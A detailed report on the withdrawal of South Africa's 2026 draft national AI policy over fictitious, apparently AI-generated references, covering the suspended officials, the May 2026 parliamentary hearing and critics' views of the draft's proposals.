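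The new panel's tasks included recommending credible sources to replace the fictitious ones. This was odd, because a replacement could only be a real article chosen to support a position DCDT had already taken. A proper reset would have meant first reading the research on AI governance in Africa and then deciding whether the proposals still made sense.

A suspension might have been the better choice. DCDT could have paused the consultation by notice, spent a few weeks checking the references and tracing how staff had used AI, and then either reissued the text or withdrawn it. That would have addressed the main concern about keeping the draft open, and might have saved months if the rest of the draft proved sound. But it would have been harder to defend politically on 26 April, when the ANC and a former DA spokesperson were both demanding a withdrawal. Moonstone reported that in May DCDT gave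 Parliament a first target of January 2027 for publishing the new draft for comment. That was eight to nine months after the withdrawal and within Pierce's estimate.

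## The investigation in the department and the suspended officials

On 30 April, four days after Malatsi withdrew the draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies announced that it had suspended two officials. It did not name them, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced a finding against either. The public has heard their side only from the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani.

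### The suspensions

Jordan-Dyani gave general grounds for the suspensions, saying in a statement that "irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the integrity of the document and that the suspensions would run while the investigation continued (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). The wording was somewhat premature, because it treated misuse of AI as established while the matter was still under investigation. DCDT has not published any charges.

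DCDT has also not published the officials' ranks or said whether they worked on drafting or quality assurance. MyBroadband called both of them "senior". The Department of Home Affairs did disclose ranks when it suspended two of its own officials at about the same time over false references in its immigration white paper. According to the department's *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI “hallucinations”*, one was a chief director and the other a director.

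Malatsi gave the investigation to the director-general. By late May, DCDT had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, Moonstone reported. Home Affairs hired an outside law firm to manage its disciplinary process. DCDT's approach is normal in the public service, where heads of department are responsible for disciplining their staff, but it is poorly suited to finding failures near the top because the person in charge of the inquiry also runs the department.

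### What precautionary suspension means

A precautionary suspension keeps an employee away from work while the employer investigates. The main rules are in the public service's disciplinary code, which the state and the unions agreed in 2003. A department may suspend someone accused of a serious offence if it believes their presence could jeopardise the investigation or endanger people or property. The official stays on full pay, and under the code the suspension is not a judgement on the case. A separate handbook with similar rules covers senior managers, from director upwards.

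The Constitutional Court held in *Long v South African Breweries* (2019) that an employer does not have to hear the employee's side before a suspension of this kind. At a later hearing, the department has to prove misconduct on a balance of probabilities, and the official can answer the evidence and call witnesses. Penalties range from a warning to dismissal.

Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that a precautionary suspension "does not give the presumption of guilt", according to Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references*. She said DCDT wanted to investigate without the two officials' involvement.

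Under the general code, an official can appeal to the minister or the minister's appointee. Malatsi might therefore have to decide an appeal by someone blamed for an error he himself had missed, which was a good reason not to discuss penalties. MyBroadband reported that in April he declined to say whether DCDT would fire anyone, because he did not want to influence the investigation.

### Seven months without an announced outcome

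The 2003 code requires a hearing within a month or 60 days of the suspension, depending on how complex the case is, though the chair can postpone it. On 26 May Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that the investigation was in its final stages, that hearings should begin within weeks, and that DCDT intended to finish within 60 days. Sixty days ended on 29 June if counted from the suspensions, or on 25 July if counted from her appearance in Parliament.

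She also promised to update the portfolio committee once the process was over. In November, officials working on the new draft told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

The two officials may still be waiting for a hearing, or DCDT may have settled their cases without announcing it. Long delays are common. Daily Investor cited a Sunday Times count of 674 suspended officials in national and provincial government, at a cost of about R800 million a year. Of these, 516 had been suspended for more than 90 days, which Daily Investor gives as the limit for finishing a case. *More than 4 000 public servants face disciplinary delays exceeding 18 months* (Mashilo, 2026) reported on the wider backlog in November.

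The government has tried to resolve suspension cases faster. In late 2023 a project covering 28 national and provincial departments raised the average share of cases resolved to 53%, according to the Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service and Administration clarifies reported suspension costs*. The department was also negotiating changes to the 2003 code. In a statement from the Parliament of South Africa, Jan de Villiers, who chairs the parliamentary committee on the public service, still complained about systems that "weaken accountability processes while taxpayers carry the cost".

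### ChatGPT and the document from Chile

According to Jordan-Dyani, the two officials acknowledged that OpenAI's ChatGPT was used to edit the draft and that nobody disclosed this during drafting. DCDT has named no other AI tool.

Jordan-Dyani said the false references came from a document that officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as context for the draft. "We're told that it's from Chile", Joburg ETC quoted her as saying. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the officials had carried fictitious references from a Chilean document into South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani replied that this was part of the investigation. She does not seem to have identified the document or explained how the officials translated it.

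The drafters of the 2024 framework had compared Chile's AI strategy with others, so it was not unusual to consult a Chilean document. But the false references are unlikely to have come directly from one. Of the seven titles that News24 and Article One reported as false, six contain the words "South Africa" and the seventh is about Africa. A Chilean policy paper would have little reason to cite any such article.

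A more plausible explanation is that someone asked a chatbot to translate the document and adapt it to South Africa, and the model adapted the bibliography too. An article on regulating AI in Chile would then have become an article on regulating AI in South Africa, with new authors and a new journal. This is a guess, but it fits both parts of Jordan-Dyani's account and would explain why the seven entries look alike and differ from the genuine journal articles in the list. A model may also have written the original "Chilean" document. Investigators could probably find out by comparing the two bibliographies and reading the officials' chat histories, neither of which DCDT has published.

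It is less clear whether AI wrote any of the policy itself. "Editing" could mean correcting the grammar or rewriting whole chapters. TechCentral reported that Malatsi said in his budget speech on 12 May that officials had used generative AI irresponsibly "during the drafting of this policy", which could cover the text as well as the references. When it announced the May hearing, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) referred to allegations that "portions of the document contained AI-generated content". Nobody has publicly identified a passage that a model wrote. The draft's repetitions and inconsistencies are not good evidence either way, because people produce them too.

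### How the references passed each stage of review

| Stage | What the people there were responsible for | Why they missed the references |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | The text and the reference list | They did not verify the entries, or disclose the use of ChatGPT |
| DCDT's management | Quality assurance and approval | DCDT had no system for verifying sources or detecting undeclared AI use |
| Impact assessment | Costs, risks and fit with national priorities | References were outside its scope |
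| Cabinet clusters | Agreement between departments | They dealt with policy, and probably assumed that DCDT had checked its sources |
| The minister's office | Comments on the drafts | It read the substance but not the bibliography |
| Cabinet | The decision to publish | It probably relied on the earlier stages |

Malatsi described his own office's part most fully in September, at GovTech, a government technology conference. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback to the department from the very first draft". But he admitted that "we didn't interrogate" the bibliography, according to Whitehead, who called this the clearest account yet of what had happened.

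In May he had put more weight on what officials failed to tell him. ITWeb (2026) reported that he told MPs there had been no red flags about undeclared AI use at any stage, and that drafts sometimes carry a disclaimer about unverified references but this one did not. The ministry therefore took the lack of a warning to mean the references were sound. He accepted that his own oversight had failed, because "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

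The September account makes it harder to treat the draft as the officials' work alone, because Malatsi's office had commented on the draft from the start. The account is also a little hard to reconcile with the published text. A robust review should have caught a timetable whose first year had already ended, or a regulator with two different names, and reviewers could have noticed either without looking anything up.

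It is still unclear when the false entries were added to the reference list. If someone added them during a late edit, the impact assessors and the clusters may never have seen them, but if they had been there for a year, many more people had a chance to notice. The saved versions of the file should show when they were added.

### Rules on officials' use of AI

When its staff wrote the draft, DCDT apparently had no rules on how they could use generative AI. MyBroadband reported that in April the department was still developing guidelines on responsible use. Malatsi told MPs in May that DCDT also lacked processes for authenticating and verifying AI-assisted work, which had left it "vulnerable". According to Jordan-Dyani, the national policy was itself supposed to provide the overarching framework for such rules. That is a weak excuse for the department responsible for AI policy, which could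 have issued a short internal instruction at any time.

In his budget speech, Malatsi promised to enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use. Reports of the hearing two weeks later differ on its progress. Moonstone wrote that DCDT had begun developing a framework. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, reported that the framework had already gone through the department's governance structures and that DCDT was enforcing it. Perhaps DCDT had approved a first version and was still working on the details.

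The new rules are meant to cover disclosure of AI use, validation of its output, and responsibility for anything that ends up in official work. Jordan-Dyani also wanted technical checks, so that DCDT would not depend on staff to report themselves. DCDT was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on common guidance and training for the rest of government.

The lack of earlier rules could help the two officials. DCDT says it does not regard using AI as misconduct in itself, and objects to the combination of undisclosed use and unverified sources. Under South African labour law, the fairness of a dismissal depends partly on whether there was a rule and whether the employee knew of it or should have known. An official could reasonably argue that nobody had told staff to declare using ChatGPT for editing, just as they did not have to declare using a spell-checker.

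Failing to verify the references is a stronger charge than failing to disclose the use of AI. Anyone who puts an article in a reference list is vouching that it exists, whichever tool supplied it, and the public service already expected its staff to do competent work. Checking sources is also better prevention than requiring disclosure, because it works whether or not anyone admits to using a chatbot. Malatsi himself pointed out that a disclosure rule fails when people keep quiet.

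### The dispute over who was responsible

Malatsi suggested to MPs that the lack of disclosure, more than the use of AI, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. This puts most of the blame on the drafters. MPs worried that the two officials were scapegoats. Jordan-Dyani denied this, saying that DCDT did not want a "punitive process". Malatsi then conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

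The ANC's MPs had blamed the minister from the start. The title of the ANC Parliamentary Caucus's April statement refers to "Minister Malatsi's use of artificial intelligence", although there is no public evidence that he used it himself. In the statement, the MPs also asked which officials had done the drafting and quality assurance. In the May budget debate, a speaker named Kobe said that a minister who had signed such a document should have resigned, according to Molefe (2026) in *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*. Schutters had argued more mildly in April that Malatsi's signature on the gazette notice made him answerable for its contents.

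Part of this dispute comes from confusing discipline with political accountability. The disciplinary code applies to employees, not ministers, who are accountable to Parliament individually and collectively under section 92 of the Constitution. Malatsi can therefore be answerable for the draft without having committed misconduct, as can, to a lesser extent, the ANC ministers who approved it in Cabinet. Malatsi has accepted this in words. He apologised in April, and TechCentral reported that he called the failure a "massive oversight" in May. The President could dismiss him for it without a disciplinary hearing.

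Senior management has received less attention than the drafters or the minister. DCDT has not accused Jordan-Dyani of misconduct, nor Omega Shelembe, who signed the foreword as acting director-general. Shelembe's signature does not show that he had any reason to doubt the references. But management was responsible for making sure somebody checked the document before it left the department. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) quoted Jordan-Dyani as calling the incident "highly regrettable".

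The drafters probably deserve most of the blame for the invented references, because they were best placed to know where the entries came from. Management and, to some extent, the minister were at fault for the lack of any later check. The hearings of the two suspended officials will not cover that failure unless one of them was in charge of quality assurance.

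## Parliament's hearing of May 2026

The portfolio committee questioned Malatsi and his senior managers about the draft in an online hearing on 26 May 2026, a month after the withdrawal, while the disciplinary cases continued. MPs learned which AI tool the officials had used and where the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies thought the false references came from, but not who had put the references into the draft or how much of the text a model had written.

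### What a portfolio committee can do

Each portfolio committee oversees one department or a few related ones, and the parties share its seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the Assembly. Under section 56 of the Constitution, a committee can summon anyone to give evidence under oath or produce documents, and can require any person or institution to report to it. A witness who ignores a summons without good reason commits an offence. Ministers and officials usually come by invitation, as they did in May. A committee can also introduce its own bill, and each October it reviews the department's spending and can recommend changes to the budget.

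The committee has much less power to act on what it finds out. Only the President can dismiss a minister, and the committee cannot discipline officials or withdraw a policy. The whole Assembly can pass a motion of no confidence in the President or the Cabinet, but the Constitution provides no such vote against a single minister. The committee therefore relies mainly on questions, publicity and recommendations.

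The chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, is an ANC MP and a former spokesperson for President Ramaphosa. TechCentral described her as, in effect, Malatsi's most senior parliamentary overseer. But the ANC holds 159 of the Assembly's 400 seats, so its members need support from other parties to pass a committee resolution.

Sangoni-Diko and Malatsi had already clashed over his directives on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The directives would let foreign companies meet black ownership rules through investment instead of selling shares. She could not cancel them herself, but in a statement from Parliament she called on Malatsi to withdraw them and promised a committee meeting in the new year.

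### The chair's first reaction

Sangoni-Diko first commented on the false references on X, before Malatsi withdrew the draft. She told him to withdraw it immediately, put it through a rigorous review "without using ChatGPT this time", and republish it once he could take full ownership of it. Malatsi had just asked the director-general to investigate, and she told Malatsi to stop looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot?", Tembo reported. She was probably guessing about ChatGPT, since the department didn't publicly name the tool until a month later, but she was right.

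When Dean Macpherson, the DA minister of public works, accused her of grandstanding, she replied that DA ministers were "the very epitome of populism". She wrote that they would learn that governance was not "pap n vleis" (maize porridge and grilled meat, a relaxed weekend meal), and advised Macpherson to "circle the wagons" and prepare Malatsi's defence. The ANC and the DA govern together, but the exchange sounded like one between a government and its opposition, and it gave the DA a reason to doubt that she would chair a hearing neutrally. Her three demands were still sensible, and Malatsi met the first that Sunday.

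### The meeting of 26 May

Parliament held the hearing later than the ANC's MPs had wanted but earlier than Malatsi had requested. The department had finished its corrective plan but not its investigation, so officials could describe the plan in detail and decline to discuss what had caused the problem.

The agenda had the same bias. In a notice the day before, Parliament said that the committee viewed the matter "in a serious light" and would hear about the circumstances of the withdrawal. But in the same notice it asked DCDT to account for the implications of the withdrawal, the way forward and consequence management, and Parliament's official schedule listed only those three subjects. According to the schedule, members also had to adopt two sets of minutes and a report, and hear DCDT on its Electronic Communications Amendment Bill, at the same meeting.

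Malatsi appeared with Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, and Jeanette Morwane. Reuters described Morwane as an acting deputy director-general, while Moonstone described her as an acting chief director, one rank lower. Malatsi explained why he had appointed a panel of outside experts, Jordan-Dyani discussed discipline and the department's new rules on AI, and Morwane presented the timetable for a new draft. The Citizen quoted the department as calling the withdrawal "a necessary act of accountability".

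MPs complained that the presentation was too brief and dealt with remedies instead of what had happened, ITWeb reported the next day. The criticism was fair, because DCDT knew what the committee wanted to hear, but the committee could have put the cause on its own agenda.

### What MPs asked and what they were told

| Question | Who asked | Answer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were DCDT's guidelines on using AI? | Adil Nchabeleng, MK Party | Malatsi: staff must disclose AI use, but DCDT had no system to catch those who did not | Whether any written instruction existed when staff wrote the draft |
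| Did anyone use AI in developing the policy, and did people oversee it? | Shaik Imraan Subrathie, ANC | Malatsi: the ministry saw no sign of it. Jordan-Dyani: ChatGPT was used for editing | Which parts ChatGPT edited |
| Did the false references come from a Chilean document? | Sangoni-Diko, ANC | Jordan-Dyani: this was still under investigation | Which document it was, and what officials did with it |
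| Could the blame stop at two officials? | Several members | Malatsi: both systems and people had failed | Which managers should have checked the references |
| Did government have the capability to lead AI policy? | Members not named in reports | Malatsi: "The truth of the matter is we don't" | How DCDT would acquire it |
| Why this panel and not a larger colloquium, and at what cost? | Members not named in reports | Malatsi: the panel combined several kinds of expertise, would work unpaid and would not replace wider consultation | How he had chosen these people over others |

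Malatsi acknowledged that DCDT lacked the necessary skills, and Moonstone reports that he hoped its staff would learn from working with the experts. Morwane had told MPs, however, that the panel would only advise and that DCDT would write the new draft. Governments often need outside help with a technology that changes this fast, so Malatsi's admission is less damning than it sounds, but it does make the panel's final review of the text more important.

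Nchabeleng was milder than his party, the MK Party, had been in April. He said there was nothing wrong in principle with relying on AI and asked about the rules. In its earlier statement, which Tembo quoted, the party had asked "what else is slipping through unnoticed?" That was probably the better question, because if DCDT could not detect undisclosed AI use in its most prominent policy, it had no basis for assuming that its other documents, including the bill on the same agenda, were free of it. None of the news reports of the hearing mentions a check of other documents.

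Malatsi had already answered the first half of Subrathie's question by acknowledging twice that AI was used in the drafting, as Goba and Molefe had reported. By late May it would have been more useful to ask which passages ChatGPT had edited and what instructions officials had given it.

The reports name only ANC and MK Party members among the questioners, so it is unclear whether the DA's MPs pressed their own minister or defended him.

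### Where the accounts differ

The most important difference is whether Malatsi said "Parliament" or "the department". The Citizen quoted him as saying that an internal drafting team would ensure "Parliament retains a prominent role" in finalising the policy, which would be a significant promise to MPs. Mzekandaba quoted him as saying it was important that "the department still takes a prominent role", which only describes who would do the work. Mzekandaba's version is much more likely, because an internal team in a department would not give Parliament any role. The Citizen also quoted Malatsi as blaming an "overlap in oversight", where he almost certainly said "lapse".

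ITWeb quoted Jordan-Dyani as saying that DCDT had been able to "locate and pinpoint" where the fictitious references came from, but in Moonstone's account she did not confirm, when pressed, that they had come from the Chilean document. The two reports probably describe different moments in the same meeting. Together they suggest that DCDT had a strong suspicion and at first presented it as a finding.

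Reuters reported that Malatsi acknowledged undisclosed use of AI in compiling the references. Jordan-Dyani described a broader use, in editing the policy document.

ITWeb wrote that MPs questioned the choice of six panel members, while Reuters and Moonstone counted seven. The lower figure probably leaves out the chair, Benjamin Rosman.

### What the hearing added

The public already knew that officials had used AI, that DCDT had suspended two people and that Malatsi had appointed a panel. The hearing mostly added details about how the department worked. MPs heard for the first time about ChatGPT and the Chilean document, and Malatsi conceded that his office had not verified each reference. These points came from the people under scrutiny, and DCDT produced no document to support them.

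Malatsi did not give the full account of the internal review that the ANC's MPs had demanded in April. Jordan-Dyani said public service rules and labour law limited what DCDT could disclose. iAfrica reported that Malatsi promised the process would follow those rules to keep it fair.

That was a good reason to withhold names in a public meeting, but a weaker one to withhold everything else. DCDT could have given MPs the Chilean document, a complete list of the false references and the dates they first appeared in the draft, without naming anyone. The Constitution also allows a committee to close a meeting to the public when this is reasonable and justifiable, so members could have asked to hear the more sensitive details in private.

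The press accounts mention no request for documents and no resolution. If members made neither, they used little of their power under section 56. A written request with a deadline would have been more useful than another promise of an update, because DCDT would have had to comply or explain its refusal.

### The deadlines, and the committee's next meeting

Besides Jordan-Dyani's 60 days for the disciplinary cases, DCDT left the hearing with a timetable for the policy. The Citizen gave the full sequence:

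- The panel would begin with orientation in June, review the withdrawn draft in July and consolidate its advice in August.
- DCDT would finish drafting in September, and the panel would review the result in October.
- Cabinet would consider the draft in November and December.
- The public would be able to comment from January 2027.

Malatsi also told MPs that he aimed to have a final policy by the end of the financial year, on 31 March 2027, but that this depended on Cabinet and the rules for public comment. The two targets were barely compatible. If DCDT published the new draft in mid-January and allowed two months for comments, as the April notice had, it would have about two weeks to read the submissions, revise the text and return to Cabinet. The reports do not mention any MP pointing this out.

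Malatsi was in a hurry because he wanted to avoid a long "policy vacuum". This was understandable, since the committee had itself pressed DCDT in February about delay. But a later target for the final policy would have done little harm and made another rushed draft less likely.

TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026) put the setback to the country's AI agenda at more than a year. The timetable MPs received implied a shorter delay. A new draft in January would reach the public nine months after the first one. In February, officials had expected to finish the final policy by the middle of the 2026/27 financial year, so it would be about six months late.

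At its next recorded meeting, a routine one, the committee was scheduled to adopt the minutes of 26 May and hear third- and fourth-quarter performance reports from DCDT, the government's communication service and the Media Development and Diversity Agency, which supports community media. Members were also due to discuss a letter from the minister about removing a member of that agency's board. The fourth quarter of the 2025/26 financial year ran from January to March, when the draft passed its impact assessment and went to Cabinet, so DCDT's report on those months gave MPs another opportunity to ask who had checked the draft before it left the department.

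## Criticism of the draft's content before and after the withdrawal

At the May hearing, MPs mostly wanted to know how the false references had got into the draft. Many people who had read the rest of the text thought its proposals were the bigger problem. Their complaints began on the day of publication, two weeks before anyone publicly questioned the references, and most would apply even if every reference had been accurate.

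### Complaints and praise in the first two weeks

On 10 April, Duncan McLeod of TechCentral published *South Africa's draft AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream*. His main concern was the seven new bodies, for which the draft gave no budgets even though the government already struggled to fund its existing institutions. *A response to Lindsey Schutters* (2026), a reader's letter to a Daily Maverick journalist, similarly contrasted the draft's noble aims with the state's under-resourced regulators.

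DCDT had accepted part of this argument in section 2.2 of the draft, which says that regulators often struggle to keep up with AI and that South Africa lacks the institutional capacity to handle risks such as algorithmic bias. In another section, DCDT also called for measures to keep skilled professionals in the country. The seven bodies would have had to hire from the same small pool of specialists as existing regulators, universities and companies. The draft's proposal to train more officials is sensible, but training is probably too slow to staff new institutions by 2027/28, when DCDT expected full implementation.

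Businesses also had some reason to expect a simpler design. After the February briefing in Parliament, Baker McKenzie told clients that the government had chosen to work through several existing regulators "rather than a single AI regulator". The gazetted draft kept the existing regulators and added an AI Regulatory Authority. ITWeb Brainstorm, a technology magazine, reported that experts from several industries asked for simpler wording, less bureaucracy and a chance to be heard.

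Law firms were more positive, though mostly about the draft's importance. In *South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy published for public comment*, four Bowmans lawyers called it "a significant step" (Coelho, Ramages and colleagues, 2026). Fasken, in the same bulletin that reported the withdrawal, called the draft's publication "a significant leap" in the regulation of AI. Ahmore Burger-Smidt of Werksmans was more cautious in the analysis published by Polity, and advised companies to study what the draft left out as closely as what it contained.

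Earlier in April, Deputy President Paul Mashatile had promoted the policy as part of a comprehensive response to technological change, SAnews reported.

Complaints about unfinished work went back two years. Critics of DCDT's April 2024 discussion document found glaring errors, half-developed ideas and no connection to the draft policy on data and cloud computing, according to *South Africa's AI dilemma* from ISS African Futures, part of the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation. Researchers writing for the Press Council then asked for clearer plans to implement the 2024 framework. DCDT added the missing connection in the 2026 draft, which refers to the data and cloud policy and would use it to govern transfers of data abroad. But DCDT again postponed the implementation plans, this time leaving them to each sector.

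### Four approaches and five options

McLeod also noticed that DCDT had not chosen how to regulate AI. Chapter 5 of the draft sets out the four general approaches and recommends combining them. It then mentions three more and says that "there must be clarity" about the best overall approach before anyone considers these. DCDT did not provide that clarity, but about thirty pages later it brought all three back under the label "OPTION", and added two further options:

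- broad principles instead of detailed rules;
- "guardrails", or boundaries within which organisations may adopt new technology;
- a "Just AI" approach, which concentrates on reducing inequality;
- legislation in sectors where it is appropriate;
- licences for high-risk AI applications.

The first three of the draft's five options all begin "The policy advocates for", which is a strange way to introduce an option. Some of the five could coexist, since Parliament could put broad principles into a law, but others conflict. A company selling diagnostic software to hospitals would need to know whether it must get a licence first or only follow a set of principles, and the draft supports both answers.

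The draft left options open partly on purpose. Months earlier, Sondlo, the department's lead on AI policy, told Daily Maverick (2025) that each sector would get a menu of options, and that "we are not going to go for legislation at all". By April, legislation was an option again, and the draft's section on data protection called for it outright.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in the explanatory note that open-ended language gave the public a chance to help finish the policy. Offering several approaches is also reasonable where sectors differ. Banks already have strong regulators and detailed rules, while a farm that uses AI to plan irrigation may need hardly any. But the department did not say which approach suited which sector, or who would choose. It came closest with the economy-first approach, for which it gave mining, agriculture and public administration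 as examples. Even the public administration example is unclear, because elsewhere the department wanted public-sector systems to meet higher standards of transparency than others.

DCDT's defence is more convincing on definitions than on policy choices. Specialists can help define a high-risk system, but whether the state should license such systems is a political decision. Commenters could have given more useful responses if the draft had stated a preferred option on licensing with reasons, or asked a direct question about it, but it did neither.

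### Too little policy or too much

In *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy*, the columnist Phillip de Wet (2026) argued that the false references were not among the draft's ten worst problems. The biggest, in his view, was that the draft "does not contain any policy". He thought Zimbabwe had done much better, with UNESCO's help, by setting achievable targets and deadlines.

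This is an exaggeration. In the draft, DCDT committed to bias tests for high-stakes systems, audits of public-sector AI, a named official responsible for each institution's AI, and a right to challenge automated decisions. Those are real decisions, though they lack detail. De Wet was right about the targets. In the draft's conclusion, DCDT told every sector to set measurable targets with a budget, but it set hardly any itself.

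De Wet also complained that the draft mentions ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence and shared responsibility, in one throwaway line and "never mentions it again". Ubuntu appears in two passages, both in the section on cultural values, and one is a full paragraph. Neither turns it into a rule that anyone could apply, so the broader complaint holds. De Wet was more accurate about intergenerational equity. DCDT called it "a central pillar" in chapter 4, but it is not one of the draft's six pillars and the draft does not return to it.

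Others thought the draft would regulate too much. *South Africa's Restrictive AI Policy Entrenches Stagnation* (2026), published by the free-market commentary site African Liberty, warned that copying Europe's approach would burden start-ups with costs they could not afford, and preferred America's lighter regulation. There is some support for this criticism in section 9.4.1, where DCDT proposed mandatory gender and human rights assessments "for all AI systems", which would include spelling checkers. But DCDT also promised in section 9.6.2 not to burden less risky applications unnecessarily, and the draft would have let start-ups test products under supervision. De Wet and African Liberty could read the draft so differently because DCDT had left much of it undecided.

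### The gaps critics found, checked against the text

Bhaso Ndzendze, who runs global engagement at the University of Johannesburg, argued in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026) that the draft had missed how AI affects universities' work with foreign partners. Ndzendze asked how universities with different rules on AI could offer joint degrees, and how the South African Qualifications Authority, which checks foreign qualifications, should treat degrees that students may have earned with AI's help.

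For higher education, the draft proposes specialised degree programmes, research grants, fellowships, exchange programmes and partnerships with other African countries, and it names four South African universities as sites for AI hubs. It does not address joint degrees or checks on foreign qualifications. DCDT could fairly reply that a national policy cannot cover every sector's problems and that these two issues belong in an education strategy.

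That reply depends on somebody being responsible for the strategy, and Ndzendze had a stronger point here. Section 4.5, which assigns roles to public bodies, leaves out the Department of Higher Education and Training. It also leaves out the departments responsible for schools, health and agriculture, which Ndzendze did not mention. DCDT had named education, healthcare and agriculture as the three critical sectors for AI.

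Nomalanga Mashinini, a cyber law lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand, wrote in The African Mirror that the false references exposed failures of research integrity and information integrity. The first requires that readers be able to verify how someone reached a finding, and the second that the public be able to trust an official source. Mashinini argued that the policy was not equipped to govern either, and wanted the next version to make deepfakes and other synthetic media one of its main pillars.

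The gazetted text has more on the second subject than this suggests. In it, DCDT promised technical and legal remedies for deepfakes, a stronger role for the Information Regulator against misinformation, and research on AI that moderates online content. It also proposed borrowing the EU's requirement that online platforms assess their own risks. However, DCDT did not define a deepfake or specify any remedy. It required watermarks to protect intellectual property, though they could also have helped people recognise synthetic images.

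Mashinini's criticism about research integrity was better supported. The draft calls for human oversight of important AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI", and for training and guidelines for public servants, but it does not require officials to verify sources or disclose that a chatbot helped write a document. DCDT could have followed almost every specific instruction in its own policy and still published the false references. Mashinini's article ends with the kind of disclosure the draft lacked. In it, she states that she used the AI model Claude to improve the article's readability and checked the substance and sources herself.

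**Support for industry.** DLA Piper thought the draft would disappoint developers because it treated AI mainly as something to govern. This is a little unfair, because the draft also proposed an innovation fund, tax breaks, grants, shared computing and easier access to government contracts. The real weakness is again that it gave no amounts or dates. The firm also worried that employers might have to prevent "unjustifiable displacement" of workers. DCDT proposed retraining and a labour-market plan, but no restriction on dismissing workers whom AI replaces.

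DLA Piper more usefully listed questions the draft left unanswered, including who counts as an AI professional, what would count as non-compliance, and how companies in a supply chain would share responsibility. DCDT had raised the first question itself when it proposed defining the term and considering a professional body. A company still could not tell from the draft what it would have to do or what would happen if it did not comply.

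### Consultation and public trust

DCDT's most prominent defender after the withdrawal was Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, which compares countries' AI policies. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* (2026), she wrote that "much of this draft policy is very good". Governments often mention ethics in their AI strategies without giving people any way to seek redress, but this draft included one. It also treated inequality and weak institutions as central problems. She pointed out that most of Africa's AI governance documents, including Zimbabwe's, are strategies, which set priorities, while a policy also assigns authority and prepares for regulation. De Wet was therefore comparing two different kinds of document, although South Africa's would have benefited from some of Zimbabwe's deadlines.

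Rachel Adams had taken part in DCDT's consultations for several years, and some of her colleagues had helped to shape the draft, so she has an interest in defending it. She also confirms from her own involvement that DCDT consulted outside experts, which was unclear from the explanatory note.

Consulting the public is harder than consulting experts, since by Rachel Adams's figures a third of South Africans have never heard of AI and another third understand very little about it. The 28 submissions in the reference list come mostly from companies, industry associations, public bodies and research or advisory groups. None is from a trade union, although the draft predicts that AI will displace workers in mining, finance, agriculture and logistics. Unions may have chosen not to comment, or their comments may be among the four submissions missing from the list. Either way, DCDT had good reason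 to approach them.

The false references made it harder to get people to comment on the draft. Dear South Africa, a website that helps the public comment on proposed laws, ran no campaign on it. In *The Hallucinated Policy*, the organisation explained that it researches a document before asking people to spend time on it, and that an early campaign would have "validated a ghost document". It wrote this with hindsight and does not seem to have warned anyone about the references. By the same reasoning, similar groups may now wait longer before they promote a government consultation.

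McCrindle called the six false references "a serious breach of public trust". In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised draft would have to win that trust back. Accurate references are necessary but probably not enough, because many people who distrusted the first draft had objected to its institutions and vague wording.

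### Do the invented references discredit the proposals?

DCDT told News24 that the false references did not affect the substance of the draft. A columnist in ITWeb Brainstorm disagreed, finding it incredible that someone had used AI only for the citations and much more likely that AI had written most of the text.

The column is not very careful. For example, it mocks the draft's executive summary, but the gazetted draft has none. Some of the draft's wording does suggest paraphrasing, though. In section 9.3.1, the list of proposals has a safety institute "advancing the science of AI safety", while the introduction has it "establish the art of AI safety". Section 9.4.1 gives POPIA, a South African statute, as an example of an international standard. A person or a program could have made either mistake. Even if a model wrote these passages, their proposals could still be good, so it is more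 useful to ask what evidence DCDT had for them.

No proposal in the draft has a footnote, so none would lose cited evidence if the false references were removed. The draft does offer other kinds of support, which vary considerably.

| Proposal | Support in the draft | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Right to challenge automated decisions | The Bill of Rights and section 71 of POPIA | Very little, since this is mainly a choice about rights |
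| Stricter rules for riskier systems | The EU's AI Act | Evidence of what the European rules cost and whether they suit South Africa |
| Start-up accelerators and an innovation fund | Programmes in Singapore and Canada | The results of those programmes |
| Retraining for workers | A list of industries at risk, and a promise of research | Estimates of how many jobs AI will affect, and when |
| Regional AI factories | A statement that they will stimulate regional economies | Likely demand and cost |

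The proposals near the top of the table hardly depend on research. For example, people who believe they should be able to contest a computer's decision about them have no reason to change their minds because an article turned out to be fake. The last two proposals depend on facts about the economy. Readers who could not check those facts had to trust that DCDT had done so, and the false references gave them good reason to stop trusting it.

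Critics can also argue that nobody read the evidence. The false references support this only for the works that did not exist. The way DCDT used some of its genuine sources is better evidence of whether anyone read them.

A 2018 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo examines how automation affects employment and wages. DCDT cited it once, for a general statement that machine learning helps people extract insights from data. The section on retraining workers, where the paper would have been directly relevant, has no citations. In a 2019 article that DCDT also listed as a reference, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can interpret directly, rather than with black boxes, whose reasoning people cannot follow. DCDT proposed only "sufficient explainability" and said that South Africa should not reject every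 system with an opaque process. There are respectable arguments for that position, but DCDT did not mention that Rudin disagreed.

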